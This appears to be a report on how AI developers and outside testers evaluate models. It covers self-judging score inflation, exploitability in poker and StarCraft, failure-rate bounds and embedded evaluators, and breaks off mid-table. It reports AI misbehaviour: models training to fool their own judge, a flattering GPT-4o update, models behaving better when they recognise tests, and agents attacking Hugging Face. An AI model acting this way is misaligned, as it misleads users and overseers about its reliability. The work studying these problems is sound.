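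A judge model may be able to pass on a trait through its scores alone. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a student's own base model as the judge and instructed it to love a particular animal. The student wrote only lists of numbers or invented words and learned from the judge's scores. To isolate the animal's effect, the researchers compared each student with one whose judge was told to love a different animal. They report that hidden traits passed through the scores. If an undesirable trait can spread this way, a judge that has it may be poor at detecting it in its students.

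### A model that learned to pass its own test

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied what happens when a model trains on its own verdicts. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, wrote several answers to school mathematics problems and judged them without seeing the correct answers. Training then made the model more likely to write answers like those it had accepted and less likely to write answers like those it had rejected. Zhou used a hidden answer key only to check the results on 1,319 separate problems.

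Self-play raised the judge's pass rate from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs, while true accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. A developer who saw only the judge's scores would have thought the model had improved, when about four in five answers were still wrong. In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of answers the judge accepted. Accuracy then rose by about 3 percentage points, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy stayed about the same, so the gap's earlier growth came from training on the judge's verdicts.

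It would be natural to bring in a judge from another family at this point. Zhou did so, using models that had taken no part in the training. The figures in this table come from one of the runs:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-play | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the trained model's own judge | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B, a larger relative | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
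| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen, Llama and Gemma, all accepting | 44% | 55% |

The model had trained only against its own judgement, but unrelated judges also accepted its new mistakes. After self-play, all three families newly accepted 255 wrong answers, 117 of which replaced answers that none of them had accepted before. Zhou's explanation is that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks, so training that makes errors look more plausible leads all of them to accept more errors.

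Training against the three judges together raised the share of wrong answers that all three accepted from 41% to 73%. The share of wrong answers accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not part of the reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

These were small models, and some of the judges were poor from the start. Gemma accepted three-quarters of the wrong answers before any self-play. Zhou also deliberately kept accuracy low by using an answer format that discouraged reasoning. The gap between the pass rate and the true accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so a more accurate model has less room for inflation. When the model could reason at length and started at 84% accuracy, the gap was only about 9 percentage points. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma as the trained model, the inflation appeared in only three of five runs.

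Selection can produce the same effect without any training. Zhou had a model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and pick the one its own judge rated highest. Compared with taking a single program, this raised the share of programs that worked only from 27% to 29%, but widened the gap between that share and the judge's pass rate from 20 to 59 percentage points. A developer that makes many versions of a model and releases the one its judge rates highest runs a similar risk.

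### The case for family judges

Human testers also get tired, disagree with each other and can't read everything. A judge from the same model family can cover thousands of situations, including rare ones that a small human team would never reach. It can apply the same instructions to old and new models, and it is as convenient and private as other internal tests. If it finds a real failure, anyone can check the transcript, and the failure counts as much as one that an outside tester found.

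The bias may also partly cancel when a developer compares two of its own models. Suppose a judge misses 30% of the harmful answers from each model and never flags a harmless one. If 20% of the old model's answers and 10% of the new model's are harmful, the judge reports 14% and 7%. Both figures are too low, but the developer would still correctly conclude that the new model gives harmful answers half as often.

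Comparing two models by the same judge's scores only works if the judge misses the same share of harmful answers from each. If the new model had trained on the judge's scores, the judge might miss 65% of its harmful answers. A true rate of 20% would then be measured as 7%, and the developer would report that harm had halved when it had not changed. Keeping the judge that scores a release out of the training loop protects against this better than choosing a judge from another developer.

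### Checks that make the scores worth more

Exact answers are the best check where they exist. A developer can compare mathematics answers with a hidden key and run tests on code. Some safety questions also have exact answers. For example, test records can show whether an agent deleted a file it was told to keep, regardless of what a judge thinks of the agent's explanation. The key has to stay out of the judge's instructions and the model's training, as Zhou's did.

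A judge can accept far fewer wrong answers if it has to answer the question itself first. When Zhou told the judge to recompute the problem and reject doubtful answers, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers in a 128-problem check. The same model, judging the same answers, accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. For the training reward, Zhou then used a stricter version in which the judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

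Having the judge answer first works only if the judge can do the task. On the coding problems, it reduced the inflation for an 8-billion-parameter judge from 38 to 23 percentage points, but slightly increased it for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. Answering first also helps less if the judge makes the same mistakes as the model it is judging. In the mathematics experiment, the answer format had held the model back, while the judge could work the problems out properly, so their errors may have overlapped less than those of a developer's two newest models would.

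Human labels show how often a judge is wrong, and a developer can use this to correct its scores. If the judge passes a proportion a of correct answers and b of wrong ones, then

true accuracy = (pass rate − b) / (a − b)

Before self-play, Zhou's judge passed about 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones. Correcting its overall pass rate of 71.6% for these errors gives an accuracy of about 21%, which matches the hidden answer key. After self-play, the same correction would give about 92%, but the true accuracy was 20%. People have to label fresh answers from each new model, because a correction that worked for its predecessor can fail.

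Kohli recounts that Dorner and colleagues proved in 2025 that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the human-labelled data needed by more than half. This limit applies when an older model judges a more capable successor. Measuring how often a judge misses rare failures takes especially large amounts of labelling. If one transcript in 1,000 contains a certain kind of misbehaviour, people would have to read about 100,000 random transcripts to find 100 examples.

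Unrelated models are still worth adding as judges, because they remove the bias towards a judge's own descendants and can catch mistakes that one family shares. But a different company's model may not be independent, so the developer should measure how often its errors coincide with those of the developer's own judge.

Finally, a developer can find some shared errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims in which exactly one was true, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models both accept both claims, they share an error. Suppose two models accept the same false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those pairs they also accept the true one. The contradictions prove that at least 6% of the pairs contain a shared error. In the other four pairs, both models accept the false claim and reject the true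 one, so their answers are as consistent as correct ones and the test misses the error.

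## What can a developer establish without outside opponents?

An exploiter can show that a system is beatable, but certifying the system requires an upper limit on how badly anyone could beat it. For some games, the developer can compute that limit itself. This is the best case for internal evidence, and it depends on conditions that few products meet.

### When self-play leads to unbeatable play

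In 1951 George Brown described *fictitious play*, one of the simplest forms of self-play, in which two players meet repeatedly. Each round, both make the move that would have done best against everything the other has played so far. Julia Robinson proved the same year that if the game has a finite number of moves and one side's gain is always the other's loss, the players' overall move frequencies approach the set of Nash equilibria. Moon (2026) notes in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* that this holds whatever the players believe at the start and however they break ties. An equilibrium strategy in such a game has an exploitability of zero, so the players' move frequencies approach unbeatable play without either player facing an outside opponent.

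In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose both players open with rock and stay with their current move when two moves are equally good. They then play paper 3 times in a row, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times and paper 12 times, and each later run is three rounds longer than the one before. After those 31 rounds, each player has chosen rock 10 times, paper 15 times and scissors 6 times. Always playing scissors is the best response to these frequencies, and it gains 5/31, or about 0.16, per round. After 100 runs (14,851 rounds), a best response gains only about 0.007 per round.

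Only the overall record becomes hard to exploit, though. In the 100th run, each player makes the same move 297 times in a row, and an opponent who noticed could win nearly all of those rounds. A developer relying on Robinson's theorem would therefore have to release something that plays like the whole history, not just like the newest version, for instance by picking a saved version at random for each game.

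The theorem also assumes that each player finds an exact best response to the other's complete record. A neural network in training finds only approximate improvements, often against recent versions of itself. The attacks on KataGo show that this can leave serious weaknesses.

Even with exact best responses, convergence can be very slow. In rock-paper-scissors, cutting exploitability to a tenth takes about 100 times as many rounds. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, proved that convergence can be far slower in other games. For every whole number k from 2 upwards, they constructed a game in which the two players' combined exploitability after t rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/t^(1/k). When k is 8, each player has 76 moves, and a tenfold reduction takes about 100 million times as many rounds.

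These games were designed to converge slowly, so an ordinary game may converge much faster. But a developer can't use the theorem to determine whether its own training has run long enough. Waiting for the system's move frequencies to stop changing won't always work either. Moon proved that in some games, a player's move frequencies get closer and closer to the set of equilibria but never settle on one.

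### A poker program nobody can beat in a lifetime

A developer can avoid these doubts by calculating the exploitability of the finished system. In January 2015, *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, by Bowling, Burch and colleagues, reported this calculation for a form of poker that people play competitively. The game has two players, fixed bet sizes and a limited number of raises. It can reach about 3 × 10^17 states, but players can't tell many of them apart because they can't see each other's cards. That leaves about 3 × 10^14 distinct situations in which a player has to make a decision.

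The poker program Cepheus learned by self-play with a method based on *regret*, which is how much better an action would have done than what the program did. For each situation, Cepheus keeps a running total of the regret for every action and chooses among the actions with positive totals in proportion to their size. If calling has a total of 30, raising 10 and folding 0, it calls 75% of the time and raises 25%. Cepheus never lets a total fall below zero, so an action that did badly early on can return as soon as it becomes useful. The computation took 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 computers.

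The team then calculated the best response to Cepheus's strategy by working through the whole game, using shortcuts from earlier research. Cepheus had an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game. This is the most any opponent can win in the long run, averaged over both seats, even if they know Cepheus's entire strategy. By comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths per game.

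To decide whether this was low enough, Bowling and colleagues imagined a perfect opponent who plays 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. Over those roughly 61 million games, the opponent would expect to win about 60,000 big blinds. But luck gives that total a standard deviation of about 39,000 big blinds, so the opponent would still have about a 6% chance of finishing behind. This was above the team's threshold of 5%, so they called the game "essentially solved".

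Matches against outsiders could not have established this. In an extended version of the paper, *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2017), Bowling, Burch and colleagues calculate that even a match of 100,000 games has a margin of error of 31 thousandths. Narrowing the margin to one thousandth would take about 96 million games, and the result would apply to only one opponent.

The calculation also made the result less dependent on theory. *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (2018) reports that researchers later found a gap in the proof that Cepheus's learning method converges, and it repairs the proof. The gap didn't affect the 0.986 figure, because the team had measured the finished strategy. The usual guarantee for this family of methods covers the average of all the strategies a program uses during training, but the team measured Cepheus's average and found it more exploitable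 than the latest strategy, so they released the latest strategy instead.

### The version that played better and was easier to beat

Once Cepheus existed, the University of Alberta team could compare its older programs in two ways. One was to play them against Cepheus, and the other was to calculate how much each would lose to a best response. These are the results for five of them, in thousandths of a big blind per game:

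| Program | Loss to Cepheus | Loss to a best response |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 22.2 | 235.3 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 18.9 | 440.8 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 10.8 | 135.4 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 8.0 | 106.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 9.2 | 37.1 |

Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better than Polaris 2008 against Cepheus, though within the margin of error, even though it was almost twice as exploitable. The team had built it by solving the game in separate pieces, which allowed a more detailed strategy but gave no guarantee about the worst case. The 2012 program was about a third as exploitable as the 2011 one, yet the two did about equally well against Cepheus.

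All of these programs came from one university, so the developer was testing its own line of systems. The best-response calculation revealed a serious regression that did not show up in match results, and it did not require an outside player.

### Where the calculation stops working

Go has about 10^172 possible states, as Wang and colleagues point out, which is more than 10^154 times as many as this form of poker. Nobody can work through them all to find a best response. Letting players choose their own bet sizes is enough to make poker far too large as well. *Solving zero-sum extensive-form games with arbitrary payoff uncertainty models* (2019) puts two-player no-limit hold'em at more than 10^160 decision points. Programs have beaten professionals at that game, but those results are evidence of average strength.

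With three or more players, the guarantee itself fails, so a faster computer would not be enough. Suppose three people each choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two collects one coin from each of them. If all three choose at random, each breaks even on average and nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. But if two of them secretly agree always to choose opposite sides, the third person will match one of them and lose a coin every round, whatever strategy they use.

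A developer could calculate that the third player's random strategy has zero exploitability against any one opponent who changes strategy, but the player would still lose every round to a coordinated pair. Fictitious play is also unreliable outside games of pure opposition. It converges in some of these other games, such as those in which all players want the same outcome, but Moon notes that Lloyd Shapley found a game in which it never reaches an equilibrium.

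A general-purpose assistant has no complete list of moves and no agreed score for every outcome, so a developer can't define the best response it would need to calculate. The developer may still be able to check a small part of the product completely. For example, if a fixed rule decides which of 500 commands an AI agent may run, the developer can test all 500. That would establish which commands the rule permits, but not whether the agent will use them sensibly.

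### AlphaStar's league

When a developer can't calculate the best response, it can train opponents to approximate it. DeepMind did this on a large scale with AlphaStar, its program for StarCraft II, a video game in which two players build bases and armies while seeing only part of the map. StarCraft strategies counter one another much as in rock-paper-scissors, so a program that trains only against its latest version may cycle through the same strategies without improving.

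DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes an early version that trained in a league of competing agents. In December 2018 it beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each, although TLO was not playing the race (one of the game's three sides) he specialised in. This version could see everything visible on the map at once, while human players have to move a camera around. DeepMind then trained a version that also had to use the camera. It was rated above 7,000 on the internal leaderboard, at least as high as the version that had beaten MaNa, but MaNa beat it in an exhibition game.

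One game is weak evidence, because a program that beats MaNa 80% of the time would still have a 20% chance of losing any single game. DeepMind also described this version as a prototype with seven days of training.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe the final league. It trained 12 agents for 44 days and saved almost 900 versions of them as opponents. The agents had three different jobs:

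- Three *main agents*, one for each race, trained to beat everyone. They played against themselves and against past versions of all the agents, with more games against the opponents that gave them most trouble.
- Three *main exploiters* trained only to beat the main agents. Once an exploiter was beating all three in more than 70% of games, or had run out of time, the league saved a copy and reset it to a version that imitated human play.
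- Six *league exploiters* looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

The emphasis on difficult opponents matters because an average win rate can hide an opponent that the agent rarely or never beats. An agent that beats 899 saved opponents every time and loses every game to the last one has an average win rate of 99.9%. AlphaStar's training process therefore selected most of the past opponents for its main agents with a weight of (1 − win rate)^p. If p is 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time comes up 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time.

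Vinyals and colleagues ran shorter experiments, with one race on one map, to see what each type of agent contributed. The main agents' rating was 1,540 when they trained alone, 1,693 with main exploiters added, and 1,824 with league exploiters added as well. A separate score for how well the whole league could avoid exploitation rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62%. The gains are large, although the test opponents included agents from a complete league, which may have favoured the version with all three types.

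AlphaStar's league was an internal pool of opponents, but its variety came largely from human play. AlphaStar began by imitating human games, and its training continued to reward human-like strategies. In another of these experiments, a version trained without any human data reached a rating of only 149, below the 418 of the game's own "Very Easy" opponent.

### Results on the public ladder

DeepMind then entered the agents anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service. According to DeepMind (2019), the agents played on the same maps and under the same conditions as people. The final agents were rated 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 for the three races, above 99.8% of ranked players. The versions that had only imitated human games averaged 3,699, so the league had also greatly improved play against outsiders.

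These were mostly one-off games against people who didn't know whom they were facing. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that such games "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". Each final agent played only 30 games.

Even so, Huang, Wu and colleagues found in the recorded games that top-ranked players had easily beaten AlphaStar with unusual strategies such as the cannon rush, an early attack with defensive cannons. Their paper, *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, also notes that AlphaStar rarely sent units to find out what its opponent was doing.

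DeepMind knew about the cannon rush, which was popular early in the 2018 league. Vinyals and colleagues included it among the strategies of the 17 agents they used to test the final league, and the main agents did better against these agents as training went on. One explanation is that people carried out the rush differently from DeepMind's agent, or better. A test pool can include a strategy and still miss the version a skilled opponent would use.

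### When the exploiters stop winning

Huang and colleagues rebuilt AlphaStar's training method and ran it for ten days. Late in the run, the exploiters became worse at finding weaknesses in the main agent. A developer who saw only these results might have concluded that few weaknesses were left.

They also trained a league of their own design for the same time. Its exploiters received specific assignments, such as strategies from human games that the main agent had rarely managed to carry out. Its agents also learned to predict what their opponents were doing. The researchers then tested both main agents against every saved agent from both leagues:

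| Main agent | Average win rate | Win rate against its worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt AlphaStar | 70.2% | 1% |
| New system | 84.1% | 44% |

At least one opponent beat the rebuilt AlphaStar in 99% of games. The rebuilt version had far less training than the original, so this result doesn't apply to AlphaStar itself. But it shows that exploiters can stop making progress while a severe weakness remains.

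A search for exploits gives only a lower bound on exploitability, and when every exploiter fails, that bound may add nothing to what was already known. Suppose the best exploiter against the Go company's program wins 20% of its games and loses the rest. With a win worth +1 and a loss −1, it averages −0.6 per game. In an even contest, perfect play scores at least 0 against any program, so exploitability was already known to be at least 0, and the failed attack doesn't raise that bound. An upper bound requires an argument that no untried opponent could do better, which the poker team's calculation provided.

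A failed search for exploits still gives some reassurance about attackers who use the same methods with less computing power. Testing several kinds of exploiter is more informative than running one kind for longer, because different kinds are less likely to get stuck in the same place.

People can also act as exploiters. Huang and colleagues asked three professionals to play 20 games each against their fully trained system and encouraged them to look for weaknesses. The system led all three at first, but its win rate fell as they learned how it played. It finished 12–8 against one player and 10–10 against the other two, so it must have lost most of its later games against those two. Huang and colleagues conclude that nobody found a strategy that could keep beating it. That is fair for 20 games, but 20 games are too few to show where the decline would have stopped.

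### Ten thousand clean trials

Most safety tests count failures instead of searching for a best response. If a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, we set this equal to 0.05. For small p, the answer is close to

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / n

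because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If a developer runs 10,000 internal trials and sees no failures, the rate is probably below 0.03%. Three million clean trials would bring the bound down to one in a million. Automated testing makes such numbers affordable, and outside testers could seldom match them.

The bound assumes that the trials are independent. If the developer wrote 100 scenarios and reworded each one 100 times, the system may pass or fail all the versions of a scenario together. The 10,000 trials would then count as about 100 independent trials, and the bound would be 3%.

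The developer also has to recognise failures when they happen. If a judge model misses 90% of them, 10,000 trials without a reported failure only show that the true rate is probably below 0.3%. If the judge is prone to the same kind of failure as the system, it could miss nearly all failures of that kind.

Above all, the rule applies only to the conditions that the developer sampled. Suppose 2% of real encounters are unlike anything in the internal pool. The trials contain no information about those encounters, so a bound that holds in every case has to allow for the system failing in all of them:

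0.98 × 0.03% + 0.02 × 100% ≈ 2.03%

The overall bound is 2.03%, nearly 70 times the original figure. Further internal trials of the same kind hardly help. A million clean trials would reduce the bound to just over 2.00%.

The system may still handle unfamiliar situations well, so this doesn't mean that it will fail 2% of the time. A developer may have good reasons to expect it to do well, such as strong results on other tasks that were new to the system. But the claim that it will do well would have to rest on those reasons, because the count of clean trials can't support it.

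The calculation also assumes that unfamiliar encounters stay at 2% of the total. An opponent can change that by seeking them out:

| Share of encounters unlike the pool | Bound on the overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 2.03% |
| 10% | 10.03% |
| 50% | 50.02% |
| 100% | 100% |

Someone who knows what the developer left out can push the bound towards 100% without changing the system. KataGo's attackers did much the same by creating ring positions, which are rare in ordinary play, in game after game.

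A developer can't learn the 2% figure from its internal pool, but it can estimate it from records of an earlier release. Suppose it sorts 10,000 real encounters into kinds and finds 200 kinds that occurred exactly once. Alan Turing and I. J. Good's method estimates the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind as 200/10,000, or 2%. That estimate holds only if the next release attracts similar users who behave similarly. The records come from outside users, so the developer would no longer be relying on internal evidence alone.

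### What internal results are good for

Internal tests are very good at catching *regressions*, where a new version does worse than an old one. Suppose both versions attempt the same 10,000 tasks. The old version fails 50, and the new one fails 90 because it fixed 20 of the old failures but introduced 60 new ones. If the versions were equally reliable, a split as uneven as 60 to 20 would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 comparisons. The developer can also examine the 60 tasks for the cause, and doesn't need to know how common such tasks are in real use to do so.

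A developer can detect forgetting by testing a system against its own past versions, as Vinyals and colleagues did with AlphaStar. In their shorter experiments, an agent that trained only against its latest self had a rating of 1,519, almost the same as the 1,540 of one that also played past versions. But they also measured each agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training, and this was 46% for the first agent and 71% for the second.

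A developer can also use internal results to establish that one version has improved on another, provided that both faced the same opponents, were scored the same way, and were not trained on the test. This is enough for many everyday decisions, such as which of two training methods to keep.

An internal failure can also be enough to refuse a release. If the standard allows no opponent to win more than 5% of games, and the developer's own exploiter wins 300 out of 1,000, the system has failed regardless of who built the exploiter. A clean result would be less conclusive, because the standard covers every opponent and the developer has tried only a few.

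The failure has to fall within the conditions the standard covers. An attack that takes a million practice games may fall outside them if each customer can play only ten.

A developer needs to take more care when the standard is a failure rate. Suppose the limit is 0.1% and a system fails 30 of 10,000 internal trials, or 0.3%. The developer should refuse the release if the trials resemble real use. But suppose it deliberately filled half the pool with difficult cases that make up only 1% of real use, and all 30 failures were among them. The system then failed 0.6% of the difficult cases, which adds only about 0.006 percentage points to its failure rate in real use. It might therefore meet the 0.1% limit for the conditions in the pool, although someone who sought out the difficult cases would see it fail about 100 times as often.

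## What do outside testers add before release, and what do the rules require?

Outside testers can test some situations that a developer's internal trials leave out. They can also check the developer's reasoning without having a product to launch. Since 2025, both have changed what people knew about particular models, although in several cases the only detailed account comes from the company whose model had the fault.

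### Two rivals test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results that August. Each had previously used these tests mainly on its own models. Models from both developers now had results on the same tests, so the exercise did for safety scores roughly what the linking games did for the two Go companies.

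According to VentureBeat, both companies found that models which reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, resisted attempts to get around their safety training. General chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse. OpenAI made both o3 and GPT-4.1, so it could have found the difference between them without outside help.

OpenAI's tests of Claude on factual questions showed that a model's error rate is partly the developer's choice. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that the Claude models often declined to answer when they were unsure, refusing up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more of them and made more mistakes. This would have been harder for OpenAI to learn from its own models, because a developer whose models all answer freely might think its error rate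 is the best that current technology allows.

The exercise could not have stopped a release, because the models were already public. Each company knew its own models much better than the other's, so small differences between the two companies' scores mean little. The access was also fragile. Engadget reported that Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools earlier that month, after OpenAI allegedly broke the terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models.

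### What government testers found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test models under voluntary agreements with developers. In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each described what the two institutes found.

Anthropic let outside testers attack prototypes of the filters that protect its models against misuse before it deployed them with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers found several weaknesses, including one so general that Anthropic redesigned the system instead of patching it. AISI also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports about OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and some led to changes.

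CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's engineers at first thought other protections made the flaws harmless. CAISI then demonstrated an attack that worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. CAISI had seen the product before launch but found these flaws in the released version, so the case is stronger evidence for continued testing than for testing before release.

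An internal team could in principle have found all of these faults. Outside testers made it more likely that they would be found, and in CAISI's case gave a reason to take seriously something that insiders had dismissed. The outside testers had access that ordinary users don't, including to non-public prototypes and details of how the safeguards worked. Companies are also likely to publicise the cases that ended in a quick repair, so these examples don't show how often outside testing succeeds.

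### An update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI said in May that its automated tests had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the new version had seemed to like it. Some of its own expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, and it released the version based on the good results.

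The users in the trial were outsiders and approved of the model, while the people with doubts worked at OpenAI. Outside opinion is a poor check on a model already trained to please outsiders, and one change in the update was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Asking users whether they liked the result therefore came close to testing the model on its own training signal, much as Zhou's judge did with mathematics answers.

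### Checking the argument instead of the model

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has checked whether Anthropic's evidence supports the company's conclusions.

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the report and some non-public material and judged the evidence inadequate. Part of the argument relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

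In the August report, which again dealt with automated research, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster but that it didn't believe the speed had yet doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR read the private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and said that a factor above two seemed plausible. From figures in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

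In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. As in February, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about catastrophic risk but criticized how the company had presented its case.

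METR also made its own estimate of the pace of progress, and most of its team concluded that by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa gives the main benchmark result as 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

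This estimate is of a different quantity from the factor in Anthropic's report, which concerned how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But both are hard to measure, and evidence this imprecise can't distinguish a factor of 1.97 from one of 2.03, so it didn't justify an answer as definite as "not yet".

METR worked from Anthropic's records and interviews with about 15 employees. It did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, so if Anthropic's benchmarks missed something, METR's analysis of the scores probably missed it too.

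Readers can't check most of the reasoning either. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers speed up. That is a reasonable concern about a report on how to make AI research faster, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

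Redaction can be lighter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said that, apart from exceptions marked in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

### Why the finished model is a late place to start

Outside testers have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Some had less than a week and others more than 20 business days, while some models were released without any outside testing. A team with four days can rerun known attacks, but it can hardly develop a new one like the one that beat KataGo. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* concludes that outside evaluators, including the US government's, lack the time and access to test models rigorously.

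Giving outside testers more time with the final version would not solve the whole problem. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks arise while a company is still using a model internally, long before release. Its example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so no test of the final version could have caught it.

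Apollo also points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model. Testers who only send questions to a finished model can't tell whether the company monitors all internal use of the model or what it does after an alarm. Apollo had an interest in this argument because it was hoping to become an embedded evaluator. But the Hugging Face incident supports its point about timing.

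The UK's AISI suggests testing a model when it passes the previous state of the art, when its developer adds something significant such as web search, and when outside advances give users new ways to draw out its abilities. By that reasoning, a certified system would need to be checked again after each major change, even if the underlying model stayed the same.

### When the model knows it is a test

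Outside testers also face the problem that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports awareness rates from 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% for experimental models. Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, also reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed this awareness and decreased when they added it.

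Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but in only 0.2% of the tasks it recognises as tests. If it recognises 40% of an evaluator's tests, the evaluator will measure a rate of 0.68%. If the next model recognises 90%, the measured rate will drop to 0.28%, although behaviour in real use hasn't changed.

Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception could appear harmless during an evaluation and then behave differently once deployed. In a position paper, Chen, Ghersengorin and Conitzer (2025) argue that evaluators need to account for such strategic reasoning, and that game theory can help them find gaps in a safety case that relies on test results.

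Outside testers may have an advantage if models behave differently with a developer's staff. In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, varied who models believed they were talking to while keeping the tasks the same. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious and reason at greater length with employees of AI companies. A developer's staff might therefore see somewhat better behaviour than the public does, and an outside tester avoids this bias only by passing for an ordinary user.

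Experts disagree about the remedy. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it's being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that random samples of real use don't let anyone anticipate new problems. Both seem right, because samples from real use are the best guide to how a model behaves now but contain few examples of situations that are still rare.

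### Evaluators with a desk at the company

In September 2026, the heads of several AI developers promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged "employee-like access" the same day.

Six days later, more than 100 people signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Adam Gleave, one of the researchers who attacked KataGo. The letter asks for at least the following:

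- Evaluators should be independent. AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings.
- Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak directly to the company's board. Any redaction should be limited in time and in purpose.
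- Companies should not retaliate against unflattering conclusions, for example with lawsuits, and evaluators' funding should be secure even if they reach them.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

Several signatories run evaluation organisations and could gain work from the proposal. But its conditions, most of which would be familiar to a financial auditor, would also restrict those organisations.

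In October, Anthropic became the first of the two to announce its arrangement, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company said it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, and compared the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Apollo Research and Transluce published their own accounts of the terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively.

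| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
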